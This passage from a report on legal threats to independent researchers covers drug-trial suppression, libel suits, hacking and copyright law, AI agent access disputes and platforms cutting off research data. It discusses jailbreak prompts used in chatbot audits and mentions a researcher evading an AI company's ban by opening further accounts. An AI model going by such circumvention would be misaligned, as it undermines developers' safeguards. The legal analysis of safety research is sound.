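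The company's shares fell 23 percent in a day after it announced the arbitration, in the week the paper appeared, according to BioCentury's *Immune Response falls on arbitration news*. A correct negative result can ruin a small company with one main product, which helps explain why sponsors want a veto. KFF Health News' *Immune Response Corp. Drops Suit Against UCSF for 'Damaging Report'* (2001) reports that the company dropped its suit in September 2001, ten months after publication. Kahn had published on time because his university supported him, but he did so without the complete data, which might have shown more about side effects and other HIV drugs.

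### The journal editors' rule of 2001

That same month the editors of *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and other leading journals announced a joint policy in *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* (2001), an editorial from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) that cited the Dong and Kahn cases. The editors said they would not review or publish articles from studies in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They accepted that a sponsor might read a manuscript first, for example for 30 to 60 days, to allow time to apply for patents.

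The rule relies on companies' interest in publicity. A drug maker wants a favourable trial to appear in a famous journal, but it has to sign the contract before it knows the result. If it insists on a veto, it may be unable to publish a good result in a journal that doctors read. The editors had no such leverage over a company that wanted to keep a failed trial unpublished, because nobody would send them the paper.

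Companies could also take their trials elsewhere. According to the editorial, commercial research firms received 60 percent of the industry's research grants in the United States in 2000, and academic centres received 40 percent. Researchers accepted bad terms because they expected the sponsor to find someone else if they refused.

Existing contracts fell far short of the rule. Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence* (2002) describes a survey of 108 medical schools. At the typical school, only 1 percent of contracts gave a multi-centre trial's authors independent access to all its data. The survey began within weeks of the new policy, so it measured conditions before the policy rather than the policy's effect.

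*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined trial plans that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of 456 plans that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 gave the company a right to block papers or at least review them first. The wording was often too vague for the researchers to separate the two, so the figure overstates the number of outright vetoes. Among 240 published trials with such a clause, 177 articles did not mention it, and another 18 suggested that the authors had been free to publish when the trial plan showed otherwise.

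Some later contracts follow the editors' model closely. The plan for an Ebola vaccine trial in pregnant women, *Safety, reactogenicity, and immunogenicity of a 2-dose Ebola vaccine regimen*, gives the sponsor 60 days to review a manuscript and up to 60 more to file a patent, and states that the sponsor has no right to suppress information. But the sponsor publishes the combined results first. Matheson (2016), in *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing*, objects that the editors still accept trials in which the company owns and analyses the data. A researcher can be free to publish and still depend on the sponsor for the data. No comparable group of journals influences the contracts between AI developers and their evaluators, who mostly publish their own reports.

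### Why American courts protect scientific conclusions

A company that has no contract with its critic needs another legal claim. In the United States it generally has to show that the critic made a false statement of fact, because the First Amendment protects opinions. American appeals courts have treated many scientific findings as opinions, even though experiments can prove such findings wrong.

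The leading case, *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), arose from a dispute between ONY and Chiesi, drug companies that sold rival versions of surfactant, a substance premature babies need to breathe. Chiesi paid for a study of hospital records. A 2011 journal article on the study reported that babies given ONY's product were significantly more likely to die than those given Chiesi's, even after adjusting for differences between patients and between hospitals. ONY said the authors had left out data showing that Chiesi's patients were healthier to begin with. It sued Chiesi, Chiesi's distributor Cornerstone, the authors and others for false advertising and for harming its business with false statements.

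The Second Circuit, the appeals court that had ruled on Selikoff's data, upheld the dismissal of the case. The judges said that scientific conclusions can in principle be verified, but that on unsettled questions they are "more closely akin to matters of opinion". Other scientists can repeat the work or challenge its reasoning, and are better at it than judges. Tushnet (2013), a law professor's analysis, lists the conditions for this protection: the data must not be fraudulent, the authors must describe their data and methods accurately, and the scientific disagreement must be legitimate. The court made an exception for fraud because even expert readers cannot easily detect invented data. Chiesi could also quote the findings in its promotional material as long as it did not misstate them. The authors had disclosed who paid them and had warned that differences in dose might explain the result,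 which further weakened ONY's claim.

In *Pacira BioSciences v. American Society of Anesthesiologists* (2023), the court applied similar reasoning to critics of a product. Three articles in the society's journal had concluded that Exparel, Pacira's non-opioid painkiller, was no better than other drugs. Pacira sued the society and 12 individuals for trade libel, the false disparagement of a product. Law Street Media's *Pacira BioSciences Alleges American Society of Anesthesiologists ‘Disparaged’ Drug in Medical Journal* lists the individuals by name. McConnell (2022), a lawyer writing on the first ruling, explains that the trial judge would not punish scientific ideas published in a journal unless there was something very like fraud.

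The Third Circuit agreed. Judge Patty Shwartz held that the statements were opinions that could not support a lawsuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Third Circuit Rejects Pacira Biosciences' Trade Libel Claim* explains that the court considered what the articles said, whether it could be verified, and the context in which it appeared. The articles presented their conclusions as tentative and ran in a specialist journal read by specialists. In its statement on the ruling, Pacira BioSciences (2023) stressed that the court had treated the findings as opinion rather than scientific fact. That is accurate, so a critic who wins such a case does not get a ruling that the science was right.

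Both suits ended before discovery, which is expensive, but Pacira's critics still spent almost two years as defendants, from April 2021 to March 2023. They were sued alongside a professional society that could organise a defence, while a researcher working alone would have had to find a lawyer within weeks.

### The Data Colada case

Three business-school professors, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, run a blog called Data Colada that examines suspicious research. In 2021 they privately told Harvard they had concerns about Francesca Gino, a professor there known for studies of dishonesty. After Harvard investigated and placed her on leave in 2023, they published four posts saying they believed her papers contained fabricated data.

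One post relied on a hidden part of an Excel file that records the order in which the program calculates formulas. Several rows were out of sequence, and the record indicated that someone had moved them from one experimental group to another. Those rows contributed heavily to the result. The bloggers posted their evidence so readers could check it.

Gino denied misconduct and sued Harvard and the three bloggers in August 2023 for at least $25 million. In September 2024 a federal judge in Boston dismissed all the defamation claims but let her pursue Harvard for breach of contract. The judge treated the bloggers' conclusions as opinions based on evidence they had shown readers. No journal had reviewed their posts, and an accusation of fraud is much more damaging than a claim that one drug works no better than another. The ruling therefore suggests that disclosing the evidence can give critics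 much of the legal protection that peer review gave in the two drug cases, although a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

The defence took 13 months. Fellow researchers started an online appeal, estimating that the defence could cost from $50,000 to $600,000 depending on how far the suit went, and donors gave more than $300,000. The bloggers had secure jobs and a large following, and a graduate student who had neither might reasonably have kept quiet after finding the same rows out of order.

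### Simon Singh and Peter Wilmshurst in England

English libel law was much harder on scientific critics. A defendant who relied on the truth of a statement had to prove it, and the losing side usually paid most of the winner's costs as well as its own. Even a critic with a good case could therefore risk losing their home by continuing to fight the suit.

Simon Singh, a science writer, wrote in a *Guardian* column in April 2008 that the British Chiropractic Association "happily promotes bogus treatments" for childhood illnesses such as colic and asthma. The association sued Singh but not the newspaper. In 2009 a judge ruled that his words were a statement of fact and that they accused the association of knowing dishonesty. Singh had not meant that and could hardly have proved it. In April 2010 the Court of Appeal held that he had expressed an opinion about the evidence, and the association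 dropped the case two weeks later. Singh's defence had taken two years and cost about £200,000, and he expected to recover only part of it.

The cardiologist Peter Wilmshurst helped lead a British trial of a device meant to treat migraine by closing a small hole in the heart. At a conference in the United States in 2007, he told a journalist that he questioned how the researchers had reported the results. The device's American maker, NMT Medical, sued him in England over his remarks, which an American website had published. The case ended in 2011 only because NMT went out of business. By then Wilmshurst had spent more than three years defending himself and run up six-figure legal costs, which he could not recover from the insolvent company.

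The two cases helped bring about the Defamation Act 2013, which covers England and Wales. Section 6 protects a statement in a scientific or academic journal, and fair and accurate summaries of it, if the editor and at least one independent expert reviewed the statement's merit before publication. A claimant can defeat this protection by proving malice. Section 6 would have helped neither man, because Singh was writing in a newspaper and Wilmshurst was talking to a reporter. Other parts of the Act would have been more useful to them. A business must now show that a statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss, courts have less freedom to hear cases against people who live abroad, and defendants have clearer defences of honest opinion and of publication in the public interest.

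### Reports that no journal has reviewed

Researchers who test AI models often publish on their own websites within days or weeks, and their results would lose much of their value if they waited for a journal. In England, section 6 does not cover such a blog post or technical report, however careful it is. The writer would have to rely on more general defences, which take longer to argue because they depend much more on the facts of each case.

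American law does not formally require peer review, but the Second Circuit repeatedly mentioned it in *ONY*. Digital Media Law Project's *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion* warned that the reasoning might leave conference talks, books and blog posts with less protection, a concern the Data Colada ruling partly answers. It also asked whether a finding that opens a new debate counts as part of an "ongoing scientific disagreement". *Third Circuit follows Second in protecting medical journals against trade libel claims* (Tushnet, 2023) observes that courts tend to treat a scientific claim as opinion when it reaches sophisticated readers along with the details, but as fact in ordinary consumer advertising. A headline telling parents that a chatbot is dangerous falls somewhere between the two.

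Testers who sell something also risk false-advertising claims. Morrison, in *Fifth Circuit Clarifies the Law on False Advertising Involving “Scientific Debates”*, thought *ONY*'s language too sweeping. In 2014 the Fifth Circuit refused to extend *ONY* to a plastics company and an affiliated testing laboratory that had told customers that a competitor's plastic released hormone-like chemicals. A peer-reviewed journal had published some of the research behind the claim, but the court upheld an order against repeating the claim in marketing. An AI testing firm that advertises its services by naming a developer's failures could face a similar lawsuit.

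A factual error is also different from a disputed conclusion. Suppose the two auditors who sent a chatbot 5,000 prompts had mistakenly counted 200 refusals as dangerous answers. Their opinion that the chatbot is unsafe might still be protected, but their figure of 400 dangerous answers would be false, and the company could prove it from the transcripts. A large AI developer would probably count as a public figure under American law, so it would also have to show that the auditors knew the figure was wrong or recklessly ignored the possibility. That rule protects honest mistakes, but the auditors may have to hand over their email to show that their mistake was honest. If they had withheld the transcripts to avoid spreading dangerous instructions, they would also find it harder to argue that readers could judge the evidence for themselves.

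These libel defences do not release an author from a promise to keep results confidential. Dong described her methods accurately and joined a real scientific dispute, as *ONY* requires of an author, but the claim she faced in 1995 was for breach of contract.

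## Security researchers, hacking law and copyright law

Drug companies retaliated against critics for what they published, but people who test software can also get into legal trouble for how they test it. In the United States, they can be sued or prosecuted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which restricts access to computers, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Courts, prosecutors and the Copyright Office have gradually reduced the legal risk under both statutes for people who look for security holes, but have done less for people who look for biased or harmful answers from AI systems.

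### Edward Felten and the Boston students

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of record and technology companies, invited the public to attack the methods it was considering for protecting music. Four of the methods were digital watermarks, faint signals hidden in a recording that a music player could detect. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and colleagues at Princeton, Rice University and Xerox reported that they had defeated all four. Anyone who wanted the $10,000 prize had to sign a confidentiality agreement, so the team gave up the money in order to publish.

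In April 2001, shortly before Felten was due to present the paper at a conference, a lawyer for the music industry warned him in a letter that publishing it could lead to action under the DMCA. The lawyer argued that the companies had given permission to attack the samples but not to disclose what the attackers learned. Felten withdrew the paper. After a public outcry, the industry said it had never meant to sue, and the team presented the work at another conference in August. Felten had meanwhile asked a federal court to declare that he had the right to publish. The judge dismissed his case in November because the companies were no longer threatening him, and so never decided whether Section 1201 could apply to a scientific paper.

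Boston's transit authority went further in 2008 and obtained a court order. Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, had found ways to rewrite the value stored on subway tickets. They planned to describe the flaws at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, while leaving out some key details. The authority said the students had not told it enough and that it needed time to make repairs. It argued that the talk would violate the CFAA's ban on transmitting harmful code.

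The day before the talk, a federal judge ordered the students to keep the information to themselves for ten days, and they cancelled. The order protected very little, since the conference had already handed out their slides and the authority had put the students' confidential report in the public court file. On 19 August, after the conference had ended, another judge refused to extend the order because that part of the CFAA was about sending code to computers, not speaking to people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, represented both Felten and the students without charge.

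### What "without authorization" means

Congress passed the CFAA in 1986 to punish hackers. It covers people who enter a computer without authorization, and people who have permission to enter but exceed it to obtain information. A company that brings a civil suit must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a "protected" computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). In practice, almost any computer on the internet counts as "protected".

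The CFAA doesn't define "authorization." If a website's terms of service determine what is authorized, giving a false name to a site that requires real ones may be a federal crime. Researchers who study discrimination often need to use false names. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics wanted to post fictitious jobs and applicants on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms ranked people differently by race or gender. The sites' terms prohibited false information, so the researchers sued the government before starting the study. In March 2020, Judge John Bates ruled that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. He then dismissed the case because the researchers had no reason to fear prosecution. The ruling favored the researchers, but it came from a trial court and did not bind other courts.

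The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) summarizes the ruling as holding that people exceed their authorization when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files or databases. Looking at permitted information for a bad reason is not enough. The majority compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it declined to say whether only a technical barrier can lower the gate or a contract can too.

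*hiQ v. LinkedIn* dealt with web pages that are open to anyone. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers might leave. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, concluded that scraping public pages is not access without authorization. When the case returned to the trial court, however, the judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. Ropes & Gray notes that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban, to which hiQ consented.

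The two auditors who want to send a chatbot 5,000 prompts would log in with their own account, so they would be allowed to access it. Asking for poison recipes breaks the company's rules on use, but after *Van Buren* it's hard to call that hacking. Their position gets worse if the company closes the account and tells them in writing to stay away. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the CFAA for continuing to use Facebook after receiving such a letter. Opening a second account after being told to stay away could therefore be unauthorized access, and *hiQ* would not help much, because a chatbot that requires a login isn't a public page.

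### Who "accesses" a website when an AI agent does the browsing

Amazon relied on *Power Ventures* when it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for users. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in California found strong evidence of a CFAA violation and barred the assistant from Amazon's systems. The Ninth Circuit suspended that order during the appeal.

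The ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) told the court that journalists and academics study online platforms with scrapers, browser extensions and AI-based tools that resemble Perplexity's, and often cannot work at the necessary scale without them. The brief argued that if offering such a tool to willing users counted as hacking, researchers would risk civil and criminal penalties too.

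On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers and that the assistant was a tool. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook. The court also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

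This reasoning is somewhat reassuring for a research group that gives volunteers a browser extension. It helps much less if an auditor runs an agent on a rented server, because the auditor is then the user and the server contacts the website directly. The judges limited their ruling to Perplexity's design and said the result might differ for a more autonomous agent. They also noted that Amazon could still enforce its terms against its own users. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks whether Amazon might now bring claims against the users.

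The ruling may not last. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). Amazon argues that website owners need to be able to set terms for powerful and possibly destructive agents entering secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. Amazon has a point, since a site can't easily distinguish a researcher's agent from a thief's.

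### The Justice Department's policy and the remaining lawsuits

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make that kind of computer or its users safer. It does not treat someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it as acting in good faith.

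A less noticed part of the policy may be more useful to AI auditors. Under it, prosecutors should not bring cases merely because someone breached a website's terms. One of its examples is creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites, much as the *Sandvig* researchers had planned. This protection applies whether or not the researcher was looking for a security flaw, but it ends once the site's owner has clearly revoked permission in writing. A cease-and-desist letter therefore matters to prosecutors, as it did to the court in *Power Ventures*.

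The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. State prosecutors have their own computer-crime laws, and California's defines access more broadly than the CFAA does. Companies can still sue under the federal statute, and X Corp. included a CFAA claim in its suit against a research group. A company would have to show the $5,000 loss, which may be difficult if the researcher only sent a few thousand prompts.

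Contract claims are the larger gap in protection, because none of these rulings stops a company from suing over its terms of service. Ropes & Gray advises businesses to strengthen their terms and technical barriers now that the CFAA is a weaker tool. A company might also claim trespass to chattels, meaning interference with its property, such as its servers. Contract damages would probably be small, since they normally compensate for a loss and answering 5,000 prompts costs a large developer very little. For most auditors, the legal fees and a court order banning further tests would be worse than the damages.

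### The copyright rule and its exemptions

Congress enacted Section 1201 in 1998, mainly to protect films and music from piracy. Because software is also copyrighted, the law also applies to someone who breaks the encryption on a car's computer or a voting machine to look for flaws. Every three years the Copyright Office invites petitions for exemptions, collects evidence for and against them, and sends recommendations to the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final rule. An exemption lasts three years unless the Librarian renews it. The Librarian adopted a broad exemption for security research in 2015 and later loosened its conditions. It now covers good-faith research on a device the researcher acquired lawfully, or on a system whose owner or operator has agreed.

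In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to bypass the protections on generative AI models in order to study bias. Academic researchers and industry groups supported him and asked the Copyright Office to broaden the permission to "trustworthiness research", which would also cover other harmful output. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such work. Copyright owners, app makers and the groups that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption objected that the proposal was far too broad and that contracts were the real obstacle.

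The Office largely agreed about the contracts. U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the petition because the research probably did not violate Section 1201 in the first place. It examined three barriers that the supporters had described:

- **Accounts.** A password system is a genuine access control, and hacking one could break the law. But the researchers were logging in with valid credentials, sometimes on a new account after a ban. Most trial courts that have considered the question have held that valid credentials do not bypass anything. The Office said it was not approving of such accounts, and they may still breach a contract or, after a warning letter, the CFAA.
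- **Rate limits.** A limit on how quickly someone may send prompts only makes a user wait. The supporters said researchers might add automatic delays, but the Office thought this closer to obeying the limit than evading it, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it. The Office also doubted, on little evidence, that switching between internet addresses would count as circumvention.
- **Safeguards against harmful answers.** Filters and safety training don't require a key or a code, and an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through them. A jailbreak prompt, which is worded to get an answer the model would normally refuse, goes through the same process as any other prompt.

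The supporters also had no examples of anyone deterred by Section 1201. One study in the record left Baidu's chatbot out of its main experiments because the Chinese company suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned a researcher, who finished the project using two more accounts. The difficulties in both cases came from account suspensions. Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten legal action against users who try to violate copyright or other intellectual property rights, but the Office found no evidence that it had threatened anyone with a Section 1201 claim.

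Much of this reasoning helps researchers. The Office called their work valuable and likely to be fair use, and warned that granting an unnecessary exemption could imply that similar research is illegal without one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that researchers threatened under Section 1201 may now have grounds to call the threat bogus. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the Center's article, had argued for the petition at the hearing, so the Center had reason to present the refusal as a partial victory, but its reading of the text is fair. The Library of Congress (2024) adopted the Office's recommendations in October 2024.

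Still, a judge doesn't have to follow the Office, which stressed that it was ruling on a limited record. Unlike the Office, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these petitions, thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as circumvention, and it supported an exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security probably remains illegal.

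A recent ruling fits the Office's narrow view of Section 1201. Google had sued SerpApi, a company that scrapes its search results, for evading a system designed to block automated searches. *dmca 1201* (Masnick and Dark Helmet, 2026), a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, reports that a judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 but let Google refile it. The judge held that the statute does not apply when the results behind the barrier contain no copyrighted material. An AI developer that sued over a jailbreak might similarly have to identify the copyrighted work the researcher reached.

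The U.S. Copyright Office has begun the next round and, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have contested. It has grouped that exemption and the petitions for new or expanded ones into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' in February 2027 and replies in March. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

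### Disclosure policies and bug bounties

Companies removed much of the legal risk for security researchers by giving permission in advance. A company publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy to tell outsiders which systems they may test and how to report what they find. In a well-drafted policy, the company states that it considers tests within the rules authorized, which removes the central element of a CFAA claim, and promises not to sue under Section 1201 or over conflicting terms of service. In return, researchers usually promise not to disrupt the service, to stop if they come across other people's data, and to give the company time, commonly up to 90 days, to fix the flaw before they publish. Companies that run bug bounties also pay researchers for the flaws they report.

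Netscape offered money for flaws in its web browser in 1995, and Google, Facebook and Microsoft started large bounty programmes between 2010 and 2013. The Pentagon followed in 2016, and in 2020 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies. They acted mostly out of self-interest, because paying a few thousand dollars for a private report costs far less than a break-in. Outsiders were going to find the flaws anyway, and those who feared legal threats could publish them without warning or sell them to a broker.

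A bug bounty that doesn't clearly authorize research can leave researchers open to legal threats. In 2017 Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, found that the drone maker DJI had left passwords and encryption keys on a public website that anyone could use to access customers' data. DJI offered him $30,000 under its new bounty programme. It then proposed a contract that he thought would silence him, and sent a letter that raised the possibility of a CFAA claim. DJI said it was asking for standard terms to protect confidential data. Finisterre turned down the money and published his account.

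### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some faults in AI systems are ordinary security vulnerabilities. If a prompt makes an AI assistant reveal another customer's files, the company can handle the report like any other security report. But a chatbot that gives women worse career advice has no vulnerability for an intruder to exploit, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that disclosure policies generally exclude such faults. The telecommunications agency suggested interpreting the existing security exemption to cover some biased or discriminatory output. The U.S. Copyright Office declined, partly because the exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission.

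That condition suits someone who buys a router and takes it apart at home, but an auditor of a public chatbot is working on the developer's machines, at the developer's expense. The Office said it would have "significant reservations" about an exemption for servers that researchers have no legal right to use, since heavy testing could make it harder to offer free services. Some researchers avoid the problem by downloading models, but their results may not apply to the products most people use. A security tester can often stay within a policy's rules, but an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a bomb has to ask it, which its terms prohibit.

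Repairs are also less definite. A programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code and check that the attack no longer works. A chatbot's harmful answers occur at some rate, and reducing that rate can also block helpful requests. In one test that the Office cites, filters made with a toolkit from the chip maker Nvidia blocked 97 to 99 percent of harmful requests, but also 2 to 5 percent of helpful ones. People disagree about what a chatbot should refuse, so the company and the auditor may not agree that there is a fault.

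This weakens the bargain behind disclosure policies. A company benefits from hearing privately about a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it may see less benefit in inviting strangers to measure its product's bias. A waiting period before publication is also harder to justify when nobody can say what would count as a fix. Suppose the two auditors give the company 90 days, then repeat their 5,000 prompts and find that the rate of dangerous answers has fallen from 8 percent to 3 percent. The company could reasonably say it had responded to the report, but the auditors would still have 150 dangerous answers to publish.

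## Social media platforms that cut off researchers' data

Like auditors of a public chatbot, social media researchers depend on the company they study, because it controls the data they need. Between 2021 and 2024, Facebook (now Meta) and Twitter (now X) cut off access to such data, sometimes for particular researchers and sometimes for everyone. The European Union has since given researchers a legal right to some of it.

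### The Ad Observatory at New York University

In 2018 Facebook opened a public archive of political ads. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, computer scientists at New York University (NYU), used it to show that Donald Trump was the platform's biggest political advertiser. Facebook welcomed that work, according to WHYY's *How external researchers struggle to understand the ‘black box’ of Facebook*. But the archive didn't show which audiences advertisers had chosen for their ads, which the two researchers also wanted to know.

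In 2020, NYU researchers released Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers installed. Whenever Facebook showed a volunteer an ad, the extension copied the ad, the name of whoever paid for it and Facebook's explanation of why that person was seeing it. The explanation might be, for example, that the advertiser had asked for "married men". The extension sent this information to the researchers without the volunteer's name. About 16,000 people took part, Edelson told a House subcommittee (*Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy*, 2021).

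The team compared the volunteers' ads with Facebook's archive and found more than 100,000 political ads missing from it. Facebook had also deliberately left out whole categories, such as ads from organisations it classed as news publishers. People who volunteer for such a study aren't typical users, so their ads aren't a representative sample of what the public sees, but a single sighting of a political ad proves that the archive should have contained it.

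In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, Facebook's public defence, Clark (2021) says that the company warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, before the launch, that the extension would break its ban on scraping. In October, Facebook sent a formal letter giving them 45 days to switch off the extension and delete the data. They refused, and months of negotiation followed.

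On 3 August 2021 Facebook suspended both researchers' accounts, which cut off their access to the ad archive's programming interface and to CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for following public posts. Edelson said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists also lost access (Common Dreams, 2021). Edelson and McCoy (2021) wrote in *We research misinformation on Facebook. It just disabled our accounts* that they had just begun studying whether Facebook contributed to vaccine hesitancy and what part it had played before the attack on the US Capitol. Facebook never blocked the extension, so it kept working.

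### Facebook's reasons and the commission's answer

Facebook said that the extension collected usernames, profile links and other information about people who had not agreed to take part. It had reason to be careful, because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users through an academic's app, and in 2019 Facebook had settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Clark wrote that the company had suspended the researchers "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order".

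Two days after the suspensions, Levine (2021), the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, publicly disputed that the settlement had required them. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, he told Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He hoped the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". He added that the FTC does not settle individual disputes, so his letter did not restore the accounts. By then, according to Lincoln Daily News, a Facebook spokesman had conceded to *Wired* that the settlement was not the reason for the suspensions. The spokesman said that it required Facebook to have privacy rules and that the researchers had broken those rules.

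The researchers had better evidence on the privacy complaint. Edelson said that the people whose names the extension collected were advertisers, and that Facebook itself treats ads as public. Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension twice and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends. Mozilla was defending its own advice, since it had encouraged people to install Ad Observer, but anyone could check the extension's public code.

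Facebook also offered the researchers its own data on how advertisers had targeted ads in the 2020 election, but they declined. Clark called that data set more comprehensive than theirs. It may have been, but the researchers could not have used data chosen by Facebook to find what Facebook's archive left out.

The researchers allege retaliation, and the record only partly supports them. Facebook objected before the extension had produced any findings, so the findings cannot have prompted the first complaint. But the penalty did little about the privacy problem Facebook described, because it left the extension running and took away the researchers' access to two tools that Facebook operated itself. Edelson told The Markup that a company truly worried about the extension would have sued or blocked it. Facebook could answer that it ordinarily closes the accounts of people who scrape its site,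 but as the researchers pointed out, it was free to make an exception for them.

When WHYY spoke to them some years later, both were still barred and relied on a partner for data. Edelson also missed news of school delays and town meetings that her neighbours shared on Facebook. The risk had a chilling effect on at least one other research institute. Rebekah Tromble, who directs an institute at George Washington University, thought the NYU team deserved legal protection. But she said in the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *Platforms vs. PhDs* that her institute could not pay for scraping-based tools because of its obligations to the university and its funders.

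### AlgorithmWatch's Instagram study

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, abandoned a similar project three weeks before Facebook suspended the NYU accounts. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed an add-on that copied the posts Instagram showed them, so the group could study how Instagram, which Facebook owns, ranked posts. The group concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians probably reached more people with posts that contained no text. Facebook denied both findings. AlgorithmWatch acknowledged that it could not audit the algorithm precisely.

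Facebook twice called AlgorithmWatch's research flawed but did not say how. In May 2021 it asked for a meeting, where it said that the group's add-on broke its terms of service and European privacy law. AlgorithmWatch says the company told it that it would have to move to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, "We did not threaten to sue them", and said the company had looked for ways to continue the study without violating privacy.

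Facebook had a stronger privacy argument against AlgorithmWatch than against the NYU researchers, because a person's Instagram feed is full of other people's photographs. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted such data on arrival, which anyone could confirm from the published code. No court considered the dispute. On 13 July the group ended the project and deleted its data, saying it could not risk a lawsuit against a company worth a trillion dollars. It went public only after it learned of the NYU suspensions.

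### Twitter's new prices

Researchers had long preferred Twitter because it gave them data freely through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. Approved academics could collect about 10 million tweets a month without paying. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that it would end free access.

Twitter's replacement data plan cost $100 a month for 10,000 tweets, enough for about 19 a month from each of the 535 members of the US Congress. Larger plans cost from $42,000 to $210,000 a month. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for researchers' access to data, calculated that even the most expensive plan offered a fifth as many tweets as an earlier research feed, at about 400 times the price. The coalition's open letter appears in Nieman Lab's *Among all of his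 mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023).

Before the new prices took effect, researchers who answered the coalition's questionnaire listed more than 250 projects at risk, and the coalition expected at least 76 long-running efforts to end. In September 2023, it ran a second survey at the request of Reuters and received 167 replies from academic and civil society researchers. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform, according to *Elon Musk's X restructuring curtails disinformation research, spurs legal fears*, the Reuters story as carried by Deccan Herald. Another 47 projects were continuing, some without fresh data.

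The coalition sent the second survey to its own members and to academic mailing lists, and people whose work had suffered had the most reason to answer. The figures can therefore serve as a minimum count of damaged projects, but not as an estimate of the share of all Twitter research that stopped. The losses also included tools that other people relied on. Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, told Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) that the closure had effectively ended Botometer, a program for detecting automated accounts that Musk had cited.

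In the same survey, 104 of the 167 respondents worried about legal action over their data or findings. X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit critic, two months earlier. One researcher studying how people on X discuss rape moved the project to another platform because of the legal risk and the poorer data.

### The closure of CrowdTangle

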